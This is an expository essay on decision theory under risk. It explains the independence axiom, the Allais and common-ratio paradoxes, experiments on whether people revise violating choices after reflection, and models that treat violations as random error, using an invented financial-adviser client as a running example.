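# Repairing preferences over lotteries that violate the independence axiom

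## Lotteries, the independence axiom and the two classic violations

Decision theory under risk studies choices between options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities. On its standard account, expected utility theory, a rational person assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have recorded choices that no such set of numbers could produce. The best known, from the French economist Maurice Allais, violate one of the theory's assumptions, the independence axiom. Such choices are a problem for anyone deciding on another person's behalf, such as an adviser investing a client's savings, because the client's choices fit no single scale of value. Some theorists have proposed several ways to revise these choices so that they fit the theory. Others,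 including the philosopher Lara Buchak, hold that some of the choices are already rational.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has a simple example: a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. A sure payment is also a lottery, with one outcome at probability 1. If a lottery L has outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

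EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u, the utility function, gives each outcome its number.

Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of the amount in dollars. The lottery above is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 17.3 + 0.2 × 14.1, or about 13.0. It pays $180 on average, and $180 for sure is worth 13.4, so this person prefers the sure $180. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and expected utility theory can represent a dislike of risk only through this curvature. Choosing a sure sum over a gamble with a higher average therefore does not violate the theory.

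The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can choose the utilities of any two outcomes freely, provided the better one gets the higher number. Only the utilities of the remaining outcomes then carry information about the person.

### The axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, started from preferences instead of numbers. Write L ≽ M for "L is at least as good as M". The mixture αL + (1 − α)N is the lottery that results from playing L with probability α and N otherwise, with the probabilities multiplied through. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, lightly reworded, the axioms are:

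- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p the person is indifferent between M and the mixture pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: for any L, M and N, and any α above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N.

Independence means that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. A preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries in the same order. A person who violates independence therefore has no such utility function.

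The axiom is intuitively appealing. With probability 1 − α you end up with N whatever you chose, so your choice matters only in the remaining cases, where it is between L and M. The statistician Leonard Savage used the same idea in his own theory as the sure-thing principle: events in which two options have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. The two conditions are closely related but not mathematically equivalent, as Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox*, and the early disputants often conflated them. The 1947 appendix in which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out their axioms contained no explicit independence axiom. The axiom emerged over the following years as other authors reworked the system.

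### The common-ratio problem

The simpler of the two classic violations uses four lotteries. Everyone chooses first between S1 and R1, then between S2 and R2.

| Lottery | Pays | Average payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | v |
| R1 | 4,000 with probability 0.80, otherwise nothing | 3,200 | 0.80 |
| S2 | 3,000 with probability 0.25, otherwise nothing | 750 | 0.25v |
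| R2 | 4,000 with probability 0.20, otherwise nothing | 800 | 0.20 |

For the last column, set u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, and write v for u(3,000). Choosing S1 over R1 requires v > 0.80. Choosing R2 over S2 requires 0.25v < 0.20, so v < 0.80. A utility function can satisfy either inequality alone, but none can satisfy both, whatever its curvature.

The fault lies with independence because S2 and R2 are only diluted copies of S1 and R1. Mix S1 with a 75% chance of nothing and the result is 3,000 with probability 0.25, which is S2. Mix R1 in the same way and the chance of 4,000 falls to 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, which is R2. In symbols,

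S2 = 0.25 S1 + 0.75 [nothing]

R2 = 0.25 R1 + 0.75 [nothing]

so anyone who prefers S1 to R1 ought, by independence, to prefer S2 to R2. The name of the problem comes from the scaling: both chances of winning shrink by the same ratio.

The probability triangle, a diagram used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), shows the same conflict geometrically. The horizontal axis gives a lottery's probability of paying nothing, and the vertical axis gives its probability of paying 4,000. S1 is at the origin, R1 at (0.20, 0.80), S2 at (0.75, 0) and R2 at (0.80, 0.20). The lines from S1 to R1 and from S2 to R2 both have a slope of 4. For someone who maximises expected utility, the lines joining equally good lotteries are straight and parallel. Their slope here is v/(1 − v), which equals 4 exactly when v is 0.80. If the lines are steeper than that, the person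 chooses S1 and S2; if they are flatter, the person chooses R1 and R2. Someone who chooses S1 and R2 must have lines that are steep near the origin, where the payoff is certain, and flatter where a win is unlikely, so the lines cannot be parallel.

### Allais's original problem

Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, used sums of 100 and 500 million francs. Later authors usually shrink them to 1 and 5 million. The first choice is between

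- A: 1 million for sure
- B: 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01

and the second is between

- C: 1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing
- D: 5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Set u(0) = 0 and u(5 million) = 1, and let w be the utility of 1 million. Preferring A to B means w > 0.10 + 0.89w, so 0.11w > 0.10 and w must be greater than 10/11, about 0.91. Preferring D to C means 0.11w < 0.10, so w must be less than 10/11.

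To see the mixtures, introduce an auxiliary lottery Q that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of playing Q is a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. All four options then come apart into an 11% part and an 89% part:

A = 0.11 [1 million] + 0.89 [1 million]

B = 0.11 Q + 0.89 [1 million]

C = 0.11 [1 million] + 0.89 [nothing]

D = 0.11 Q + 0.89 [nothing]

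In both choices the real comparison is 1 million against Q. The 89% part is common to the two options on offer, and between the first choice and the second it changes from 1 million to nothing. By independence that change should make no difference. Economists call this the common-consequence problem, to set it beside the common-ratio problem, where the shared part stays the same (nothing) and its weight goes up. Allais had an example of the second kind too. As Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, present it, a person prefers 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, yet prefers a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. (Mongin thinks the original example had a more complex structure than that.)

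Mongin shows from the record of a 1952 conference in Paris that Allais's argument was about the "rational man", not human weakness. Allais believed that very prudent people choose A and D and are right to. His chief opponents were the economist Paul Samuelson and Savage, who had at first chosen A and D but later changed his mind. The paradox came to be read mainly as an experimental refutation only in the late 1970s.

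Both derivations assume that people regard a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent as the same. We rely on this when we split B into an 11% chance of Q and an 89% chance of 1 million. Someone who chose A and D might reject this assumption rather than independence. Mongin notes that the standard experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations, and that most theorists blame independence partly because this makes alternative theories easier to build. A repair aimed at independence could therefore change the wrong assumption.

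### How often people choose this way

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), which proposed an alternative to expected utility, is the source of the usual figures for the common-ratio problem. Ninety-five people answered on paper, with no money at stake. The sums were in Israeli pounds, when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. In the first problem 80% chose S1, and in the second 65% chose R2, so at least 45% must have made both choices. Kahneman and Tversky add that over half the respondents violated expected utility theory, but the raw data are lost, so nobody can calculate the exact share who chose both S1 and R2.

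*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) gives 82% and 83% for this pair of problems. Those percentages come from a different pair in the 1979 paper, a variant of Allais's problem with a choice between 2,400 for sure and a gamble on 2,500. Of the 72 people who answered that pair, 61% made the two choices that together violate independence.

The effect also occurs when neither option is certain. Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000, and 86% of 66 respondents chose the 3,000. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% chose the 6,000. The smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both pairs, so under expected utility theory a person should make the same choice each time. The effect extends to prizes other than money. Most people preferred a certain week in England to a 50% chance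 of three weeks in England, France and Italy, but most preferred the longer trip when the chances were 10% and 5%.

The 1979 results have held up when the same questions were asked again. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated them with 4,098 participants in 19 countries, and 94% of the items replicated, though some of the effects were weaker. Results across the wider literature are more mixed. Blavatskyy and colleagues gathered 143 versions of the common-ratio experiment from 39 articles. They found the standard effect in 59.4% of them, no effect in 30.1%, and the reverse effect, with R1 and S2 as the favoured combination, in 10.5%. For Allais's own problem, the corresponding shares were 46.9%, 33.3% and 19.8%. The common-ratio effect was more likely when the probabilities were scaled down severely, when the middle prize was close to the top one,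 when the prizes were large and hypothetical, and when the lotteries were presented as plain lists of probabilities instead of in two stages. The Kahneman and Tversky version has most of these features, so its 80% and 65% are probably towards the high end of what an adviser should expect. Some economists suspect that random error accounts for much of the pattern, but Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues reject this explanation in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, based on new experiments.

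### The example client and the idea of a repair

Percentages describe groups, and an adviser has one person to deal with. Take an invented client who has made three choices:

- S1 over R1
- R2 over S2
- 3,000 for sure over a 90% chance of 4,000.

On the scale used above, the first choice puts v above 0.80, the second puts it below 0.80, and the third puts it above 0.90. The third choice is consistent with the first but widens the conflict with the second. The client's choices about sure things now imply a value of v that is at least a tenth of the scale from nothing to 4,000 higher than the value implied by the choice about long shots.

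A gap of that size affects advice. Suppose the adviser must choose for the client between a 50% chance of 3,000 and a 42% chance of 4,000, a pair the client has never considered. The second option is worth 0.42. The first is worth more than 0.45 if v is above 0.90, but less than 0.40 if v is below 0.80. Expected utility theory gives a firm answer in both cases, but the answer depends on which of the client's choices the adviser uses to estimate v.

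A repair is any rule that takes choices violating independence and returns a preference that satisfies it. The returned preference may be incomplete, leaving some pairs of lotteries unranked, or it may apply to redescribed outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure 3,000 counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing. A repair that ranks every pair and keeps the original outcome descriptions must give up at least one of the three choices. Giving up R2 is enough, whereas keeping R2 means giving up both of the others. Counting the choices given up slightly favours keeping the ones about sure things, but this is weak evidence because the count would change with a different set of questions.

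We can ask of every repair which of the client's choices it overturns, what data it needs, and what would show it to be wrong. A crude rule such as "trust any choice that involves a sure thing" overturns R2 and needs no data beyond the choices already made. Evidence against the rule would have to come from the client, who might see that S2 and R2 are only a one-in-four chance of getting S1 and R1 respectively, and still keep R2 and give up S1.

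## Showing people the conflict and letting them choose again

The most direct way to repair conflicting choices is to show them to the person who made them and ask again. Over lunch at the Paris conference of May 1952, Allais put his two problems to Savage, who chose A and D and so violated an axiom of his own theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage reports that he later reconsidered and reversed one of the two choices, and that he had thereby "corrected an error". Experimenters have since tested how many other people would do the same. Their results differ widely, partly because they asked the question in different ways.

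### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage imagined that a draw from a hundred numbered tickets decides what each option pays. His own prizes were 500,000 and 2,500,000 dollars. With the 1 and 5 million used earlier, the four options look like this, in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

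On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so Savage decided he could ignore those tickets. On the first eleven, A and C are identical, and so are B and D. Both problems then come down to whether he would rather have 1 million for certain or ten chances in eleven of winning 5 million, which is the lottery Q from Allais's problem. Savage preferred the million. He therefore kept A and switched from D to C, though he admitted his first answers still attracted him.

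The correction can also go the other way. A person who would rather have Q should keep D and give up A. The table doesn't prove that anything needs correcting, because ignoring tickets 12 to 100 already applies the sure-thing principle. A follower of Allais can refuse to ignore them, arguing that they make the million certain under A and that certainty is worth having. The table is useful because it shows which step the two sides disagree about.

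Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, ask what Savage's change of mind proves. They start from a doubt that the philosopher John Broome raised about theories of rationality. If you believe that rationality requires your preferences to fit a certain pattern, and you notice that they don't, how could you reason from that belief to having preferences that do? Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage avoids this difficulty because his reasoning does not begin with a premise about what rationality requires. He looks at the prizes, settles a simpler question about his own taste, and arrives at a new preference between C and D. So a person can reason their way into satisfying the axiom, and someone else could teach them to do it.

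This does not justify someone else making the correction for them. Many economists who design policies to counteract people's errors assume that each person has consistent underlying preferences that faulty thinking distorts. To recover those preferences, an outsider must know which choice was faulty. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of a person who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. At least one of these choices must change for the preferences to be transitive, but the cycle doesn't show which. The outsider would have to find an error in the reasoning behind a particular choice. An adviser faces the same problem with the example client's choices of S1 and R2.

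Savage was also a single case, and he had a theory to defend, but Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that decision makers normally correct such anomalies when they notice them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa later built on this idea, defining a way of behaving as rational for a person if they have no wish to change it after seeing it analysed. Under that definition, experiments can show whether the Allais pattern is a mistake, and the answer may differ from person to person.

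### Hearing the arguments

The earliest experiments relied on persuasion. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make some choices and read arguments on both sides, then discussed several axioms with each of them for about half an hour. Most of the executives' choices agreed with the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. But an experimenter can easily lead people towards an answer in conversation, and later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had done so.

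Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of a conversation in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Their 29 subjects answered a version of Allais's problem with no money at stake. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again. Few people changed their choices, and violating the principle remained the most common response.

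Because 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis, experimenters at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 subjects and real payments, and published the results in 2024. At first 60 people (41%) violated the principle, and after reading the arguments 61 did. But many people had switched: 32 of the 60 who read Savage's argument switched to obeying the principle, and 33 of the 87 who read Allais's argument switched to violating it. The initial violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, which is B with C. Afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern.

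Part of the shift toward the Allais pattern comes from the study's design, so the shift alone doesn't show that reflection brings out a settled preference for that pattern. Nobody read an argument for choosing B and C, because there doesn't seem to be one, so the people who had chosen that way were given only reasons to change. More people moved from obeying the axiom to the Allais pattern (31) than in the opposite direction (16), but many more had read the argument for moving that way. Savage's argument changed the minds of 53% of its readers, compared with 36% for the argument for the Allais pattern.

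The result still casts doubt on the hope that explanation alone will remove violations. Over a third of the subjects obeyed the principle both times, and about a fifth violated it both times. The remaining 44% switched between obeying and violating it after reading a single argument. When people like them reconsider, their choice may depend on which argument the adviser presents.

### Asking people which rules they want to follow

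In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) avoided presenting arguments by first asking people which principles they wanted their choices to satisfy. Their 110 subjects, mainly Ohio State University undergraduates, looked at rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they said whether they wanted the experimenters to apply it on their behalf or preferred to choose for themselves. Their answers could affect their earnings. Six rules were standard axioms, six were the opposites of those axioms, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call control axioms, and six were meaningless fillers. Under the opposite of independence, for example, a person who prefers one lottery to another must reverse that preference once both are mixed with a third.

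Subjects accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%. They then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Three quarters of those who had accepted independence broke it at least once. In general, people who accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who did not.

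Finally, each subject saw any rule they had accepted next to the choices that conflicted with it. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. The table gives the results as percentages of conflicts. Branch independence means that if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with the same thing in both should not reverse the preference between them. This principle follows from independence, and Allais's own problem tests it.

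| Rule accepted and then broken | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the lotteries to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Independence | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38 | 28 | 24 | 10 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

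Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from the top row that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. The support is weaker for independence itself. Subjects changed their lotteries about twice as often as they dropped the rule, but the largest group did neither. Branch independence had more support. Subjects corrected their lotteries in more than half of its conflicts and never dropped the rule, but there were only 22 conflicts, all from a single question.

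The opposite rules test whether people change their lottery choices merely to agree with whatever rule they ticked earlier, since people who do so should also do it for an absurd rule. The six axioms pass this test as a group. When subjects resolved a conflict by changing only one side, they changed the lotteries in 79% of cases for the standard axioms and 36% for the opposites. Independence does not pass. In a follow-up with 500 people online, shown in the last two rows of the table, subjects corrected breaches of independence about as often as breaches of its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier choices online, and independence is also the hardest of the six rules to understand.

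Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, went back to the original data and reproduced the published figures without finding any coding errors. They then analysed each axiom separately, so that people with many conflicts no longer counted for more than people with few. Subjects corrected their lotteries reliably more often for the standard axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second, despite its name, is different from the independence axiom. It requires that an option you choose from three still be your choice when one of the others is removed. Bayle and colleagues then tested this principle on 451 new people online. Those who had accepted and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite.

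For branch independence, the conclusion depends on the choice of statistical test, because the difference is significant under the original test but not under the new one. Neither test provides strong evidence, since only eight of the laboratory conflicts involved the opposite of branch independence. The negative result for independence is better supported because it draws on several hundred online conflicts.

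Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the violations. People may reject the axiom, or they may find mixtures of lotteries so hard to think about that they don't recognise a violation even when it is in front of them. An adviser should respect a rejection but clear up a confusion. One finding from the online study is evidence against confusion being the only cause. Among people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking, 36% changed their lotteries to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If confusion were the only cause, the more reflective people should have sided with the axiom more often.

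### Breaking the axiom into easier steps

If independence is hard to understand all at once, an experimenter can present it in parts. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) split it into six simpler principles, each of which requires a person to give the same answer when one choice is presented in two ways. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices that would fix their yearly spending in retirement. The choices involved only probabilities of 50% and 25%. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole procedure.

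When a student's answers to two presentations differed, both appeared on one screen. The student said whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations or whether the choices should match. A student who wanted them to match could change either one, but could also keep both or swap both. The same question also appeared with many pairs of choices that already matched.

Among the 237 students who attended twice, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. They revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make people change. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that the random variation in the students' choices fell by roughly 70%, with no clear change in their average attitude to risk.

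Both classic derivations assume one of the six principles, that a two-stage lottery is as good as its one-stage equivalent. Violations of this principle fell from 26.1% to 8.9%, so most of the students who had violated it did not seem to reject it on reflection.

Violations of another principle did not fall, going from 13.9% to 14.2%. This principle requires people to make the same later choice whether or not their plan includes an earlier stage where they turned down a safe investment. Perhaps some students thought that passing up a safe sum should affect how they took later risks. Benjamin and colleagues tested one model of this idea, which predicts bolder choices after giving up the safe sum, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

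The reasons students gave for their revisions suggest that reconsideration may not always uncover what a person wanted all along. In 45.7% of cases, they said they had made a mistake at first. In another 38.4%, they picked the answer "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both as endorsements of the axioms, reasoning that deliberation helped the students understand their preferences. But if the questions produced the new preference, other questions might have produced a different one.

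Before any reconsideration, 68.1% of a student's choices were the same in both sessions, and afterwards 72.2% were. Most of the students faced different sums the second time. For those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. The students' choices therefore became slightly more alike across the two sessions, but by much less than the drop in inconsistencies within each session would suggest.

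### Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest disagreement is between Nielsen and Rehbeck and a later experiment that altered their design. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) tested 237 people in Bonn on four axioms, including branch independence but not full independence. They counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and no longer breaking it, and as intentional if the subject ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of all cases fitted one of these descriptions, and roughly 70% of those were intentional. For branch independence, 90.6% were intentional.

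Several features of the designs could explain such a gap. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people approve of a rule too readily when it is stated in the abstract, because it looks simple and logical and nothing on the screen reminds them why they might want an exception. An argument about a particular choice can remind them, as Allais's did in Osnabrück.

The opposite rules may have added to the effect by making the standard axioms look good in comparison. In Bonn, where Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules, only 40% of subjects accepted branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. But they also drew the rules differently and called them "choice assistants" instead of decision rules. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from leaving out the opposite rules.

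They did test another possible explanation, the way the lotteries appear on the screen. In a ticket table like Savage's, a person can see that if ticket 1 comes up, B pays nothing while A would have paid a million. That comparison can lead people to break the axiom to avoid regret, but a bare list of prizes and probabilities does not show which payments go together. The main Bonn subjects could see the connection. Among a further 112 people who saw the same lotteries as bare lists, the intentional share for branch independence was 86.5%, close to the original 90.6%, so the display seems to have mattered little.

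Who could revise mattered much more. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only among people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it, whereas in Bonn everyone could revise everything, including people who had declined the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues removed those people, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. For branch independence, it fell from 90.6% to 62.5%.

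Neither way of counting is neutral. The Ohio design excludes the people most likely to defend their violations. The Bonn design treats declining a rule as rejecting it, yet Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it unaided, has little reason to hand over the decision. If such a person breaks the rule without seeing why, and then changes nothing because they are tired or confused, the Bonn design counts the violation as intentional. Herweg and colleagues reply that in 29% of the intentional cases the subject had changed their mind about the rule during the experiment, which a tired person would not do. In the other 71%, though, the subject declined the rule at the start and never adopted it, so inertia could explain many of these cases.

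Subjects may also feel pressure to please the experimenter. Slovic and Tversky saw that the more clearly an experimenter explains an axiom, the more strongly subjects may feel that they ought to obey it. The opposite rules in Ohio show that people do not accept just any rule, but cannot show that people accept a sensible one freely. Benjamin and colleagues criticise their own wording on these grounds. Their screens told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, and they now recommend "and".

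Experiments that never mention a principle avoid most of this pressure. In one that Benjamin and colleagues review, Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman let people revise some of their earlier choices between risky options. Consistency with expected utility, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. People moved somewhat towards the theory without any hint from the experimenters, though much inconsistency remained.

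### What one client can settle

Savage's method carries over to the common-ratio problem. An adviser can lay out the example client's second choice like this:

| Option | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| R2 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

Both options pay nothing on tickets 26 to 100. If the client ignores those tickets, the remaining choice is between S1 and R1, and the client has already chosen S1, the sure 3,000.

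Suppose the client switches from R2 to S2. All three recorded choices are then consistent, and they imply that v, the utility of 3,000 on a scale where nothing is 0 and 4,000 is 1, is above 0.90. The adviser should therefore take the 50% chance of 3,000 over the 42% chance of 4,000, even though the client has never considered that pair.

The client might instead keep R2 and decide that S1 was the mistake. R2 also conflicts with the client's preference for a sure 3,000 over a 90% chance of 4,000, so the adviser has to ask about that choice too. If the client also gives up that preference, the advice on the new pair reverses.

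From either answer, the adviser learns which of the original choices the client disowns, which the choices alone could not show. How much weight the answer deserves depends on how the adviser asked. The Osnabrück results are a reason to present both arguments, whether the adviser is a person or software. The client should be free to change either choice, both or neither. It also helps to include some choices that do not conflict, since a client who revises those as readily as the others is probably just responding to being asked. The adviser should repeat the questions some weeks later. The Cornell students began their second session with fewer inconsistencies than at the start of the first, but more than at the end of it. If a client returns to R2 after a month, the adviser has good reason to doubt the repair.

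People often leave the conflict unresolved. Nearly half of the Ohio conflicts over independence ended with the subject still accepting the rule and still breaking it. Fatigue probably explains some of this. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar and people had more chances to revise, the share of conflicts left alone rose from 33% at the first chance to 65% at the last. An adviser with one client and a handful of questions can avoid most of that fatigue, and can also check that the client understands the options, for instance by asking what each one pays if ticket 22 comes up.

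A client who answers correctly and still wants both S1 and R2 may say that the 3,000 is worth more when it is guaranteed. This client has understood the sure-thing principle and rejected it, so by Gilboa's definition there is no error to correct. The adviser can still ask the client directly about the 50% and 42% chances. But reconsideration hasn't given the adviser a utility function for making choices that the client will never see.

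## Treating the violation as random error

A client who picks S1 and R2 may have chosen one of them by mistake. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich the same choices between lotteries eleven times each, the students gave the same answer all eleven times in only 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once. Many economists therefore model a person as having an expected-utility preference and choosing with some random error. On this view, repairing the preferences means estimating the utility function behind the choices and discarding as noise whatever it doesn't explain. Unlike asking the client to reconsider, this method gives a reason to distrust one choice more than another.

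### Two places to put the noise

The usual version adds an independent random error to the value of each lottery. The client compares the expected utility of S1 plus one error with the expected utility of R1 plus another, and takes whichever total is higher. The probability of each choice then depends only on the gap in expected utility. With v as the utility of 3,000, as before,

P(S1 over R1) = F(v − 0.80)

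P(S2 over R2) = F(0.25 × (v − 0.80))

where F increases with the gap and equals one half when the gap is zero. The gap shrinks to a quarter in the second line, but the errors stay the same size, so they matter more.

A common choice for F is the logistic curve, which makes the log odds proportional to the gap. Suppose the client takes S1 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the gap by four changes the odds to the fourth root of 4, about 1.41 to 1, so the client takes S2 about 59% of the time. This client maximises expected utility apart from the noise, yet chooses S1 and R2 in 33% of trials and the opposite pair, R1 and S2, in only 12%. An experimenter who compared those two figures would find a common-ratio effect that is absent from the client's underlying preferences. Noise can also produce the reverse effect. If the client prefers R1 and takes S1 only 20% of the time, the same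 calculation shows that the client takes S2 41% of the time.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed the other version in 2006, in which the utility function itself is random. On each occasion the person draws a utility function and maximises its expected value exactly. In the example, v would vary from day to day, and the client would take S1 whenever v was above 0.80. The condition for taking S2 is the same, so the client must take S1 and S2 equally often, however v is distributed. The general requirement, which Gul and Pesendorfer call linearity, restates the independence axiom for frequencies. Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, must leave the frequency of each choice unchanged.

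Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, regard random utility functions as the more faithful way to add noise to the theory. If each lottery's value instead has its own separate error, the values that guide a choice almost never fit a utility function, so the person almost always violates independence and can even choose a lottery that is plainly worse than the alternative. But random utility functions fit the evidence badly. They predict that people choose S1 and S2 equally often, whereas the 1979 subjects chose S1 80% of the time and S2 35%. Over the 143 experimental designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, the averages are 67% and 48%. If noise is to explain these figures, at least some of it has to come from separate errors on each lottery.

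### Whether noise can reverse a majority

When all the choices come from one person and the noise is additive, shrinking the gap moves the probability of choosing S2 towards one half but never past it. A person who usually takes S1 would therefore take S2 at least half the time. The 1979 figure of 35% is below one half, and far below the 59% that logistic noise predicts.

But those subjects were 95 different people, and random error can produce a pattern in a group's choices that it can't produce in one person's. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) work out how far this can go in the appendix to *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer S1 and S2, and always choose S1 but pick between S2 and R2 at random. The other third prefer R1 and R2 and always choose them. Then 67% of the group choose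 S1 and only 33% choose S2, although everyone's underlying preferences satisfy independence.

If noise affects everyone at least as much in the second problem as in the first, the share choosing S2 must be at least half the share choosing S1. In the 1979 experiment, that minimum is 40%. The observed 35% is lower, but with 95 people the difference is only about one standard error. If noise can affect the first problem more for some people and the second more for others, the share choosing S2 can fall 50 percentage points below a majority share for S1, which lowers the minimum to 30%. The best-known figures in this literature therefore rule out a single noisy expected-utility maximiser, but not a mixed group of them.

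Scaling the chances down further gives a better test. In an experiment that Leland and others published in 2019, which is in the collection of Blavatskyy and colleagues, 137 people chose between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $40, and between versions with both chances multiplied by 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 or 0.05. In the unscaled choice, 93% took the $30. The table shows the percentage who took the safer option in each choice and the percentage that logistic noise would predict for a group of identical people.

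| Chances multiplied by | Predicted from noise | Lotteries as lists of probabilities | Lotteries in frequency form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 87 | 79 | 95 |
| 0.50 | 78 | 68 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 55 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 53 | 31 | 68 |

When people saw plain lists, their support for the safer option fell faster than the noise model predicts. In the last row it reached 31%, below even the looser lower limit of 43% for a mixed group. When the same lotteries appeared in frequency form, support fell more slowly than predicted and the majority never reversed. Random error of a fixed size cannot explain both columns. However, neither column shows a reversal at a scaling factor of 0.25, which is the factor in the client's problem.

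### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the bias by asking people to name amounts. In the client's case, the two questions would be what sure payment is as good as R1 and what payment, received with probability 0.25, is as good as R2. Under expected utility both payments have a utility of 0.80, so they should be equal. Someone who truly prefers S1 and R2 would name less than 3,000 for the first and more than 3,000 for the second.

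In an experiment published in 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people paired questions of this sort online. Individuals differed a good deal, but the answers showed no systematic common-ratio preference. The same people then made paired choices, where noise could produce a common-ratio effect even for people whose valuations showed no such preference. If that result holds generally, an adviser would usually be right to treat the client's R2 as a slip.

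Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the valuations have biases of their own. Without noise, a person whose utility is the square root of the payment values R1 at 2,560. If the utility of R1 is instead too high or too low by 5, with equal chances, the two resulting valuations average 2,585. The average rises because valuations are found by squaring utility, so the high error raises the valuation more than the low error reduces it. In the scaled-down question, the person has to find a payment whose utility, multiplied by 0.25, matches R2. An error of 5 is therefore divided by 0.25 and becomes an error of 20 in the utility of the payment, which raises the average valuation to 2,960. The averages differ by 375 even though the person's underlying preferences satisfy independence.

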